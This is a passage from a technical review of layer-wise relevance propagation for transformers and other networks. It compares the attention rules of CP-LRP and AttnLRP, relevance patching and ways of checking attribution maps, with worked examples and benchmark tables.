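In the two-token example, CP-LRP gives token 1 a relevance of 3 and token 2 a relevance of 2, which conserves the output of 5. But masking token 1 makes softmax give all the weight to token 2, which raises the output to 8. Masking token 2 lowers the output to 4. The leave-one-out scores are therefore −3 and 1, so CP-LRP marks token 1 as evidence for the output even though its presence lowers the output. CP-LRP cannot detect this effect because it does not account for how masking one token changes the attention weight on the other.

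According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, early implementations also applied LRP rules only inside the attention blocks and did not redistribute relevance through the feed-forward layers' activation functions, so results from that code do not test the attention rule alone.

### AttnLRP sends relevance through softmax

Achtibat and colleagues objected that CP-LRP cannot explain how a model chooses where to attend. AttnLRP therefore also propagates relevance to the queries and keys. Leaving out the small stabilising constants, it works as follows:

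1. It splits the relevance of each product A_ji V_ip equally between the attention weight and the value. The weight receives R(A_ji) = Σ_p (A_ji V_ip / 2O_jp) · R(O_jp), and the value receives the same terms summed over j.
2. It passes the relevance of the attention weights to the scores with a linear approximation of softmax: R(S_ji) = S_ji · (R(A_ji) − A_ji Σ_k R(A_jk)).
3. Each score is a sum of products of query and key components, so AttnLRP splits its relevance equally between the query and the key.

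Relevance passes unchanged through activation functions and the division step of layer normalisation. Splitting relevance equally between the factors of a product matches their Shapley values when each factor's reference value is zero.

In the example, the values of tokens 1 and 2 receive relevance of 1.5 and 1, and so do their attention weights. The score of token 1 receives 1.1 × (1.5 − 0.75 × 2.5) = −0.41, and the score of token 2 receives 0. The negative sign is right, because a higher score for token 1 moves attention away from the larger value. Token 1 still ends up with positive relevance because its value receives 1.5.

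The relevances add up to 2.09, so the softmax step loses 2.91 of the original 5 units. Achtibat and colleagues accept this loss and assign it to a hidden bias, since softmax produces nonzero weights even when all scores are zero.

The softmax rule also depends on any constant added to every score, even though the constant has no effect on the model's output. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the attention weights and the output unchanged, but the relevances of the scores become −4.16 and 3.75. A bias in the layer that computes the keys produces this kind of shift. The bias absorbs the difference in relevance if the rule for that layer includes it in the denominator, but the difference reaches the tokens if the software leaves biases out.

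### The original comparison

Achtibat and colleagues compared the two repairs in 2024. For the first three tasks in the table, they removed inputs from least to most relevant and in reverse, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. The last two columns give the share of questions from SQuAD v2, a reading test, for which the most relevant token in the passage lay inside the correct answer. Higher values are better throughout the table.

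| Method | ViT-B-16, ImageNet | LLaMA 2-7B, film reviews | LLaMA 2-7B, Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Attention rollout with gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| CP-LRP | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | 6.06 | – | – | – | – |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 | 0.94 |

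(Attention rollout multiplies the attention weights of successive layers. The version in the table also uses their gradients.)

AttnLRP came first or tied for first in every column, but its attention rules do not explain all of its lead. On the vision transformer, AttnLRP used LRP-γ in the linear layers. Giving CP-LRP the same rule raised its score from 2.53 to 6.06, and AttnLRP's attention rules added only another 0.13. LRP-γ needs careful tuning in vision transformers, the problem lifted-γ tries to solve.

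AttnLRP's largest gain over CP-LRP was 46 percentage points, on Mixtral, which sends each token to a few of its subnetworks and so also uses softmax and multiplication outside attention. The gain was 3 points on Flan-T5-XL, which uses only standard attention layers. LLaMA 2 provides better evidence for the new rules taken together, because AttnLRP was clearly ahead on both of the tasks tested with that model.

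The SQuAD scores measure overlap with the answer, but a model may also rely on other parts of the text. The scores also depend on the choice of overlap measure. When Achtibat and colleagues compared all the positive relevance with the answer on Mixtral, AttnLRP scored 0.72, while AtMan, which suppresses tokens in the attention layers and measures the effect, scored 0.83.

### A different result on BERT

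You et al. judged AttnLRP less favourably, using leave-one-out scores as the standard. They explained the predictions of BERT-base, a 12-layer language model, on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and on full reviews (IMDB). They masked one token at a time, recorded the change in the logit of the predicted class, and correlated these changes with the relevance scores. They also measured the gap between the two removal curves.

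| Method | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated Gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Leave-one-out scores | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

On SST, CP-LRP correlated much better with the leave-one-out scores, but AttnLRP had the slightly larger gap. AttnLRP was better at finding the tokens whose removal hurts the prediction most, while CP-LRP was better at finding those that hardly matter. On IMDB, the two methods' correlations were almost the same, and CP-LRP had the larger gap.

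The last row helps to explain why a good score on one measure does not guarantee a good score on the other. On IMDB, ranking tokens by their leave-one-out scores produced less than half the gap of either LRP method. A long review often repeats the same opinion, so removing one word changes little even if the word belongs to an important group. You and colleagues also removed tokens in blocks of 16 for the IMDB curves, whereas the correlations concern single tokens.

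The way You and colleagues scaled the maps may also explain part of the correlation gap on SST. As in their test on digits, the scaling reverses every sign in a map whose sum is negative. AttnLRP loses relevance in the softmax step, so its sums may be negative more often than those of CP-LRP, and the reversals would lower its average correlation.

### Two ways softmax could mislead

You et al. attribute AttnLRP's lower correlation to two errors in the softmax step. They call one a structural bias. If all the scores are equal, softmax spreads its weights evenly by default, and they argue that LRP then spreads relevance evenly over tokens that provide no evidence. But when the scores are exactly zero, the printed formula passes on no relevance, because it multiplies by the score. The layer's relevance is still wrong, because the half that went to the attention weights is lost.

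The other is a linearisation error. The rule uses the slope of softmax at the current scores, but removing a token can change its score a lot, so the approximation can overstate the effect or miss it almost entirely. Suppose the two tokens with values of 4 and 8 both have scores of 10. The output is 6, and AttnLRP gives the scores relevances of −5 and 5, yet setting token 1's score to zero would raise the output by only 2, to 8. If the scores are 10 and 0 instead, the output is almost exactly 4 and the slope is nearly zero. Token 1's score gets a relevance of about −0.001, but setting it to zero would again raise the output by 2.

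To find where the problem arises, You et al. switched individual layers or groups of layers in BERT from AttnLRP's treatment of attention to CP-LRP's. The table shows some of their results.

| Layers with constant attention weights | SST, correlation | SST, gap | IMDB, correlation | IMDB, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (AttnLRP) | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| 1 to 6 | 0.29 | 0.82 | 0.29 | 6.37 |
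| 7 to 12 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 6.73 |
| 2 to 12 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.26 | 6.76 |
| All (CP-LRP) | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On SST, most of the gain in correlation came from the upper half of the network. Layer 10 made the largest difference of any single layer, raising the correlation to 0.32. You et al. conclude that the softmax rule does the most harm in the middle and later layers. The IMDB results support this less clearly, since switching only the last two layers lowered the correlation to 0.20, while switching the first seven to nine gave the highest value, 0.30.

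A mixture of the rules did best on SST's removal curves. Using AttnLRP's rule in layer 1 and constant weights in all other layers gave a gap of 0.98, well above either method alone, and the same correlation as CP-LRP. This mixture was the best of more than thirty combinations and was selected on the same data used to compare them, so the result needs confirmation on other texts and models.

The ablation also cannot isolate the effect of softmax, because switching a layer to CP-LRP changes two things at once. Relevance no longer passes through the softmax, and the values receive twice as much relevance because the attention weights no longer receive half. Testing an intermediate version that sends half of the relevance to the weights and discards it there would help separate the two effects.

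### Relevance for positions

Attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers add information about each token's position. In *Revisiting LRP* (2025), Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues point out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers gave this information no relevance of its own.

Some models add a position vector P_i to the token's embedding E_i, the vector that represents the token itself. The relevance of the sum then has two sources, and Bakish and colleagues divide it in proportion to them, component by component:

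R(P_i) = P_i / (P_i + E_i) · R(P_i + E_i)

If a component of the embedding is 1, the matching component of the position vector is 3, and their sum has a relevance of 4, then 3 units of that relevance belong to the position vector. A map that shows only the embedding's share omits those 3 units and violates conservation.

Many recent language models, including the LLaMA and Qwen families, instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on the position. For these models, the repair treats the rotation as one factor of a product. It assigns the rotation half the relevance of the rotated query and half the relevance of the rotated key, and records this share separately for each layer. A token's final score is the sum of the positive relevance of its embedding and of its positions in all layers.

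Bakish and colleagues report that their method clearly outperforms AttnLRP on text and image tasks, including tests with LLaMA 3. In some cases, positional relevance alone did better than established methods. This supports recording positional relevance, but the rule for rotations is crude because it assigns half of the relevance even to a rotation by zero degrees, which changes nothing.

The last step also undoes part of the repair, because it keeps only the positive relevances. A token whose components have relevances of 5 and −4 gets a score of 5 instead of 1. The scores in the final map therefore no longer add up to the model's output, even though the propagation rules conserve it, and the map cannot mark a token as evidence against the prediction.

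### A rule for every operation

Each new architecture has usually required new LRP code for its particular layers. Lee and Millan Arias (2025), in *Always Keep Your Promises*, instead break networks down into basic operations, such as addition and matrix multiplication, and give each its own rule. Their software, DynamicLRP, follows the record of operations that deep learning libraries keep for computing gradients.

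That record lacks some of the numbers LRP needs. The derivative of a + b is 1 with respect to both terms, so the library doesn't store a and b, but LRP cannot divide the relevance between them without their values. DynamicLRP postpones the division, continues backward until it finds stored values from which it can reconstruct a and b, and then divides the relevance.

DynamicLRP has rules for 47 types of operation, which covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including Llama 3.2-1B, Qwen3-0.6B, the speech recogniser Whisper and a Mamba model. The software can therefore compute a map for these models, but coverage does not measure whether the map is faithful. Lee and Millan Arias tested faithfulness on four models.

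| Model | Measure | DynamicLRP | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | Area between removal curves | 1.46 | 1.46 (AttnLRP) |
| VGG-16 | Area between removal curves | 1.77 | 1.69 (LRP in the Zennit library) |
| RoBERTa-large | Top token inside the model's answer | 97.5% | – |
| Flan-T5-large | Top token inside the model's answer | 98.6% | – |

When they checked the top token against the correct answer instead of the model's own, the figures were 93.7% and 95.1%.

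The tie on the vision transformer provides no evidence about AttnLRP's softmax rule, because Lee and Millan Arias skipped softmax in that test and sent relevance only through the final matrix multiplication, much as CP-LRP does. DynamicLRP processed 9.7 images per second, compared with 6.0 for the AttnLRP software, but needed 1.6 GB of memory instead of 0.96.

Because DynamicLRP works on single operations, its relevance map depends closely on how the programmer wrote the network, including the order of multiplications. DynamicLRP can also split a sum's relevance in proportion to the absolute values of its terms, so a negative term receives positive relevance, as in ratio-based splitting at skip connections.

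### Relevance patching inside language models

Researchers who study the internal workings of language models often care more about which components matter than which words do. Achtibat and colleagues gave an early example with Phi-1.5, a small language model. The model completed a sentence about where the ice bear lives with "Arctic", and AttnLRP identified a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When the researchers switched that neuron off and strongly amplified a neuron for sweets, the model continued a similar sentence with the treats of a candy store. This confirms that the two neurons together can steer the output, but one example is not enough to establish whether LRP ranks components correctly in general.

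Activation patching measures a component's effect directly. One runs the model on two prompts, copies the component's activation from one run into the other, and records how the output changes. Each component needs its own run, so the method is slow. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once by multiplying each change in activation by the gradient. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ from LRP, defined so that a component's relevance is its activation times ρ:

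estimated effect = (n_patch − n_original)ᵀ ρ

Here n_original and n_patch are the component's activations for the two prompts. Relevance patching (RelP) needs two forward passes and one backward pass, the same as attribution patching.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared the two estimates on 100 pairs of prompts in which two people go somewhere and one gives the other an object. The model has to name the recipient, and the second prompt of each pair swaps the two people's roles. The table shows the correlation with activation patching, first for attribution patching and then for RelP. The residual stream is the running total to which each layer of a transformer adds its output.

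| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75 → 0.97 | 0.98 → 0.96 | 0.20 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.67 → 0.88 | 0.96 → 0.98 | 0.55 → 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74 → 0.85 | 0.46 → 0.97 | 0.01 → 0.96 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 → 0.90 | 0.98 → 0.99 | 0.51 → 0.97 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.70 → 0.87 | 0.88 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.95 |
| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.68 → 0.92 | 0.93 → 0.97 | 0.72 → 0.98 |
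| Qwen2-7B | 0.23 → 0.55 | 0.40 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.62 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.39 → 0.77 | 0.94 → 0.96 | 0.91 → 0.95 |

RelP came closer to activation patching than attribution patching did in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was the attention outputs of GPT-2 Small, where both estimates were good. The improvement was largest for feed-forward outputs, where attribution patching was almost useless on GPT-2 Large.

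These results do not show whether CP-LRP or AttnLRP works better, because Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used no special rule for attention. They treated the denominator of layer normalisation and the nonlinear factor of each activation function as constants, and applied LRP-0 to the linear layers. For Qwen2 and Gemma2, which contain multiplicative gates, they added the half rule. The gains on GPT-2 and Pythia must therefore come from the rules for normalisation and activation functions, so repairing those two operations helps a great deal even if softmax keeps its ordinary gradient.

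RelP also identified groups of components in Pythia-70M that make verbs agree with their subjects. These groups reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those found with Integrated Gradients, which needed ten steps along its integration path for each estimate.

In all three families with more than one model, RelP's correlation for the residual stream fell as the models grew, most steeply in Qwen2, from 0.92 to 0.55. Qwen2-7B is by far the largest model in the experiment, so the cause could be something specific to it. Still, RelP's accuracy on a small model is not a reliable guide to its accuracy on a large one.

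Two papers from 2026 build on these rules. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* proposes another efficient way to attribute a model's output to its components. *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses AttnLRP's rules to score tokens in models that process both text and images, then uses the scores to reduce false statements while the model is running. Here, an error in the softmax rule could change the model's answer as well as the explanation of it.

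## How should a rule be chosen and its map checked?

No LRP setting is reliable for every network. The z⁺-rule obscures differences between classes, LRP-0 reintroduces the gradient's noise, and a value of γ that suits one model can be far too low for another. An analyst therefore has to choose a setting for each network, and a poor method of choosing adds further error.

The 2019 overview *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* advises choosing a rule for each layer partly by asking people which explanation they understand best, as Sixt and Landgraf noted. This favours maps that match what people already believe. Suppose a model recognises cancer by a mark at the edge of the microscope slide. If one composite's map highlights the edge and another's highlights the glands, a pathologist will find the second easier to understand, although the first accurately shows what the model uses.

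*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes causal validity from causability. An explanation has causal validity if changing the highlighted region changes the prediction, and causability if it helps an expert reach a clinically meaningful understanding. The map of the slide edge has causal validity but not causability. Choosing rules by how their maps look selects only for causability, so it can discard maps that would have exposed a faulty model.

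### Searching for the best settings

A search chooses rules by a score instead of by how the maps look to a viewer. Pahde and colleagues used a search because LRP has so many possible settings. Five candidate rules in each of four groups of layers already make 625 composites. The best settings do not transfer well, since merging batch normalisation into neighbouring layers was enough to change the best γ for VGG-13. Tuning can also matter more than a new method. On a vision transformer, LRP-γ accounted for almost all of AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP. A comparison between a tuned method and an untuned one may therefore mostly measure the effect of tuning.

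The winner also depends on the score. One common choice is infidelity, which Sarpong and Commey describe as the average squared gap between the effect that a map predicts and the effect that occurs. If the test removes sets S of inputs, it is the average of

(Σ_{i in S} R_i − [f(x) − f(x without S)])²

In the first worked network, removing x1 lowers the output by 3, removing x2 raises it by 2, and removing both lowers it by 5. Averaging over these three removals gives the following values.

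| Setting | Map | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (7, −2) | 5.33 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1/3 | (5, 0) | 2.67 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (4, 1) | 3.33 |
| z⁺-rule | (3, 2) | 5.33 |

Choosing γ to minimize the squared error between the scores and the single effects would give 1/3, the only setting that assigns x2 zero relevance. Conservation requires the two scores to add up to 5, but the two single effects add up to 1, and the squared error is smallest when the excess of 4 is split evenly between the inputs. Choosing γ for correct signs would give a value below 1/3. Deletion curves could not be used to choose between the settings, because all four maps rank x1 first.

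Stability is also a risky criterion for choosing a map. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* points out that some physical systems respond strongly to small changes, for example near a tipping point. A map that changes abruptly there may be correct, and choosing the steadiest map would rule it out.

Searches also select settings that scored well by chance. If thirty settings are equally good and their measured scores have independent errors, the top-scoring one will look about two standard errors better than it is, or about three with 625 settings. Analysts can correct for this by choosing the setting on one set of inputs, reporting its score on another, and adding a second metric that the search did not optimise.

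### A forecast with known equations

A metric is easier to trust when somebody knows the right answer. The geoscience study used the Lorenz-63 system, whose three equations are

dx/dt = 10(y − x)

dy/dt = x(28 − z) − y

dz/dt = xy − (8/3)z

A network with three hidden ReLU layers learned to predict the state 0.25 time units ahead, with a normalised error of 0.67%. From the equations alone, the study calculated how each future variable depends on each current one, and built three references from these derivatives:

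- The derivative itself is the reference for sensitivity, meaning the effect of a small change.
- The derivative multiplied by the current value is the reference for gradient × input and LRP.
- The derivative averaged along a path from a baseline state is the reference for Integrated Gradients and Shapley values.

The study compared seven methods at 500 states, including three versions of LRP. One version used LRP-ε with ε = 0.1 in every layer. The other two replaced LRP-ε in the penultimate layer, one with the z⁺-rule and the other with LRP-γ.

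Changing the rule in that single layer alone altered the explanation. The signed scores of LRP-ε and LRP-γ had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input, but those of the z⁺ version had only 0.68. Without the signs, the correlations were 0.90 and 0.50. Weather reflects a balance of opposing tendencies, such as heating and friction, and the z⁺-rule drops one side. The study therefore advises against the rule for outputs that can be positive or negative, but finds it reasonable for an output such as radar reflectivity, which cannot be negative and where the extreme values matter most.

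LRP was good at showing how the current values, measured from zero, add up to the forecast. When the attribution methods were compared with the reference built for their own family, their signs were right in 90% to 100% of cases and the sizes of their scores correlated with the reference at 0.86 to 0.99, excluding the z⁺ version. When they were compared with a reference built for another family, the signs were right in 65% to 76% of cases and the correlations fell to between 0.19 and 0.33.

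LRP's signed scores were almost uncorrelated with sensitivity, so they were a poor guide to where a small measurement error would have the largest effect. Near the centre of the system's butterfly-shaped path, where x and y are close to zero, a tiny change in either can send the trajectory into the other wing. Gradient × input, which LRP-ε closely follows, gives x and y little relevance there because it multiplies their derivatives by values near zero.

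The reference for LRP is gradient × input computed with the true derivatives, so this benchmark favours rules that stay close to gradient × input and cannot show that they are better by other standards. A mismatch with the physics may also come from the network, since LRP explains the network rather than the weather. For six of the seven methods, agreement with the matching reference was weakest in the calm regions, where the forecasts were best. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can forecast well with the wrong derivatives, and a faithful map would show them.

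Other benchmarks with known answers rank the rules differently. On CLEVR-XAI, the z⁺-rule did best and LRP-ε in every layer did very poorly, almost the reverse of the Lorenz-63 result. CLEVR-XAI tests whether a rule finds the right object, while Lorenz-63 tests whether it gets the signs and sizes right. In the brain-scan test, all four LRP composites had high false-positive rates. In 2022, Mamalakis and others built a synthetic regression benchmark whose output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, so every contribution is known exactly. This design leaves out interactions between inputs, which Lorenz-63 includes. No ranking of rules holds across all these benchmarks, so an analyst should pick the one that resembles the question at hand.

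### Searching thousands of maps for shortcuts

Many people use LRP to find shortcuts, features that correlate with the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the task. A single map covers only one input, which may not contain the shortcut. Spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) computes maps for a whole dataset and groups similar ones, so inputs on which the model uses a shortcut should form their own cluster.

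Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested SpRAy on ResNet-18 classifiers, most of them trained on sets of 1,000 images in which a shortcut was strongly tied to the label. In the symmetric sets, the shortcut was present in 2% of one class and 98% of the other. In the asymmetric sets, it was present in half of one class and 2% of the other. In a fifth dataset, of ovarian follicles, follicle size was a natural shortcut. Delzer and Bender computed the maps with concept relevance propagation, a version of LRP that can restrict relevance to chosen channels.

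Individual maps could clearly expose a shortcut. One classifier's task was to distinguish smiling from unsmiling faces, and a watermark in the corner was usually bolder on the smiling ones. On an unsmiling face with a bold watermark, the map marked the mouth as evidence for "not smiling" and the watermark as evidence against it.

Sorting the images was harder. In the next table, the rare images are those in which the usual link between shortcut and label does not hold. The counts are calculated from the group sizes and percentages that Delzer and Bender report.

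| Task and shortcut | Rare images found | Images marked as rare that were rare |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square, background brightness, symmetric | 19 of 20 | 19 of 21 |
| The same, asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 9 of 9 |
| Smiling, watermark, symmetric | 13 of 20 | 13 of 42 |
| Cancer in tissue, hospital's colour cast, asymmetric | 9 of 10 | 9 of 11 |
| Maturity of follicles, size | 162 of 239 | 162 of 237 |
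| Blond hair, gender, both versions | No usable clusters | – |

The tissue result is worse than its row suggests, because in the class where both colour casts were equally common, a third of the labels were wrong. SpRAy also produced no usable clusters for the asymmetric watermark set, and found clusters in only one class of the symmetric tissue set. (The study's text names the symmetric watermark set as the failure, but its tables give results for that set.)

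Some clusters followed features that nobody had planted, such as a black bar across tissue images or the background colour of portraits. These may be real shortcuts, but the data had no labels to check them against. The blond-hair classifier relied less on its shortcut than the others did. Its accuracy on the symmetric set, averaged over the four combinations of label and shortcut, was 72.7%, compared with 51.3% for the watermark classifier. Part of the failure on gender may therefore be due to the weaker shortcut rather than the maps.

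Delzer and Bender found that clear heatmaps did not predict successful clustering. Their maps of faces were readable but did not cluster, while their maps of squares looked poor but clustered almost perfectly. Success depended on whether the maps within a group resembled each other and differed from those of other groups. This is further evidence against choosing a rule by appearance.

These results are probably close to the best that SpRAy could do on such data. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so Delzer and Bender drew the clusters by hand. They had tried many settings and knew which shortcut to look for, and they doubt that someone without that knowledge could do the same. The study did not compare propagation rules, so it does not show whether another rule would have done better.

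Mistakes in the labels can cause an attempted repair to lower accuracy. One correction method, which retrains the follicle classifier to respond less to size, raised average accuracy from 72.5% to 79.8% with true labels but lowered it to 68.8% with SpRAy's labels.

### Step 1: State the rules and settings

Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use attribution methods:

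1. the model, its training and the output being explained
2. what counts as a feature, and any clipping, smoothing or scaling before display
3. the baseline
4. what it means for a feature to be absent
5. the path or sampling design
6. the axioms that the method satisfies and violates
7. approximation error and random seeds
8. the result of a randomisation test
9. a measure of faithfulness or stability
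10. known failure modes in the setting

These items do not include the propagation rule, although the same survey counts the conservation rule among the five choices that define a method. An LRP study should also report the rule and parameters for every layer, how it handles biases, batch normalisation, skip connections and attention, the relevance at the output, and the number of settings tried.

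A complete description lets others reproduce a map and find the cause when results differ, as they did between the two versions of Binder and colleagues' stability test. It does not guarantee that the map is correct. Analysts should also choose their settings, and keep to them, before they look at the maps they intend to interpret.

To choose those settings, they can plant a shortcut in the training data that resembles the one they fear, confirm that the model uses it, and keep the rule that finds it. Sarpong and Commey recommend this kind of test for text classifiers, where a planted word is easy to control. A rule that finds a planted word may still miss a subtler cue, as the results for gender suggest.

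### Step 2: Explain a second class

Comparing the signed maps for two classes detects rank-1 convergence. The analyst should use both a close competitor and an unlikely class, and compare the maps before scaling them, since scaling can enlarge a negligible difference. For regression, another output can replace the second class. In Lorenz-63, for example, the forecasts of x, y and z each have their own map. The test cannot be used on a model with a single output, because reversing the sign of the starting relevance only reverses the sign of the map.

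Two classes may legitimately depend on the same inputs. Removing a highlighted region and recording both class scores shows how much the maps should differ. Comparing the maps cannot detect noise, which also differs between classes, and a composite can pass the comparison if it separates the regions correctly but produces a fixed pattern inside each one. Noisy maps also easily pass the randomisation test in the checklist.

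### Step 3: Check conservation in every layer

Adding up the relevance after each layer, including the relevance assigned to biases, shows where relevance is lost or gained. This would catch the errors that LRP-αβ and the z⁺-rule make at neurons whose contributions all have the same sign. The final sum alone can miss errors because a loss in one layer can offset a gain in another. If the starting relevance is a contrast between classes that sums to zero, each layer's total should also be zero, rather than the logit.

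Conservation says nothing about which inputs receive the relevance, so this check would miss the interference in the two-sensor example.

### Step 4: Remove inputs and groups

The analyst removes inputs, one at a time and in groups chosen in advance, and compares each change in the output with the total relevance of the removed inputs. This can reveal relevance scores with the wrong sign, and groups of low-relevance inputs that together affect the output as much as one high-relevance input.

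The replacement has to be plausible. Innani and colleagues warn that artefacts such as a black square on a tissue slide distort the result. In weather data, changing the temperature at one point but not the pressure can produce a physically impossible state, so *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* suggests changing whole structures, such as a weather front.

Retraining the model after each removal avoids implausible inputs, but it no longer tests what the original model used. If two inputs are copies of each other and the model uses only the first, a model retrained without the first will use the second and be just as accurate. The first input then looks unimportant, although the original model depended on it. Similarly, in a study of air pollution, a few inputs held about 80% of the relevance, and a model retrained on them alone did about as well as the original. This shows that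 those inputs were sufficient, but not that the original model used them in the right way.

Removal cannot separate an informative input from a suppressor either.

### Step 5: Rewrite the network

The last step is to merge batch normalisation into the neighbouring layer, split one linear layer into two, or regroup a product. After confirming that the outputs are unchanged, compute the map again. If the map changes, some of the relevance depends on how the programmer wrote the network.

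Rescaling an input can change its relevance. Suppose a model subtracts the average of 15 from a temperature, divides by 5, and multiplies by 2. At 20 degrees the output is 2. If the rescaled temperature is the input, gradient × input gives it a relevance of 2. If the raw temperature is the input, the model is 0.4 times the temperature minus 6, so the temperature gets a relevance of 8 and the bias gets −6. Both maps are correct, but the first is relative to the average temperature and the second to zero degrees, so the analyst has to state which reference point was used.

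Rewriting cannot detect errors that both forms share, such as the gradient noise in LRP-0 maps.
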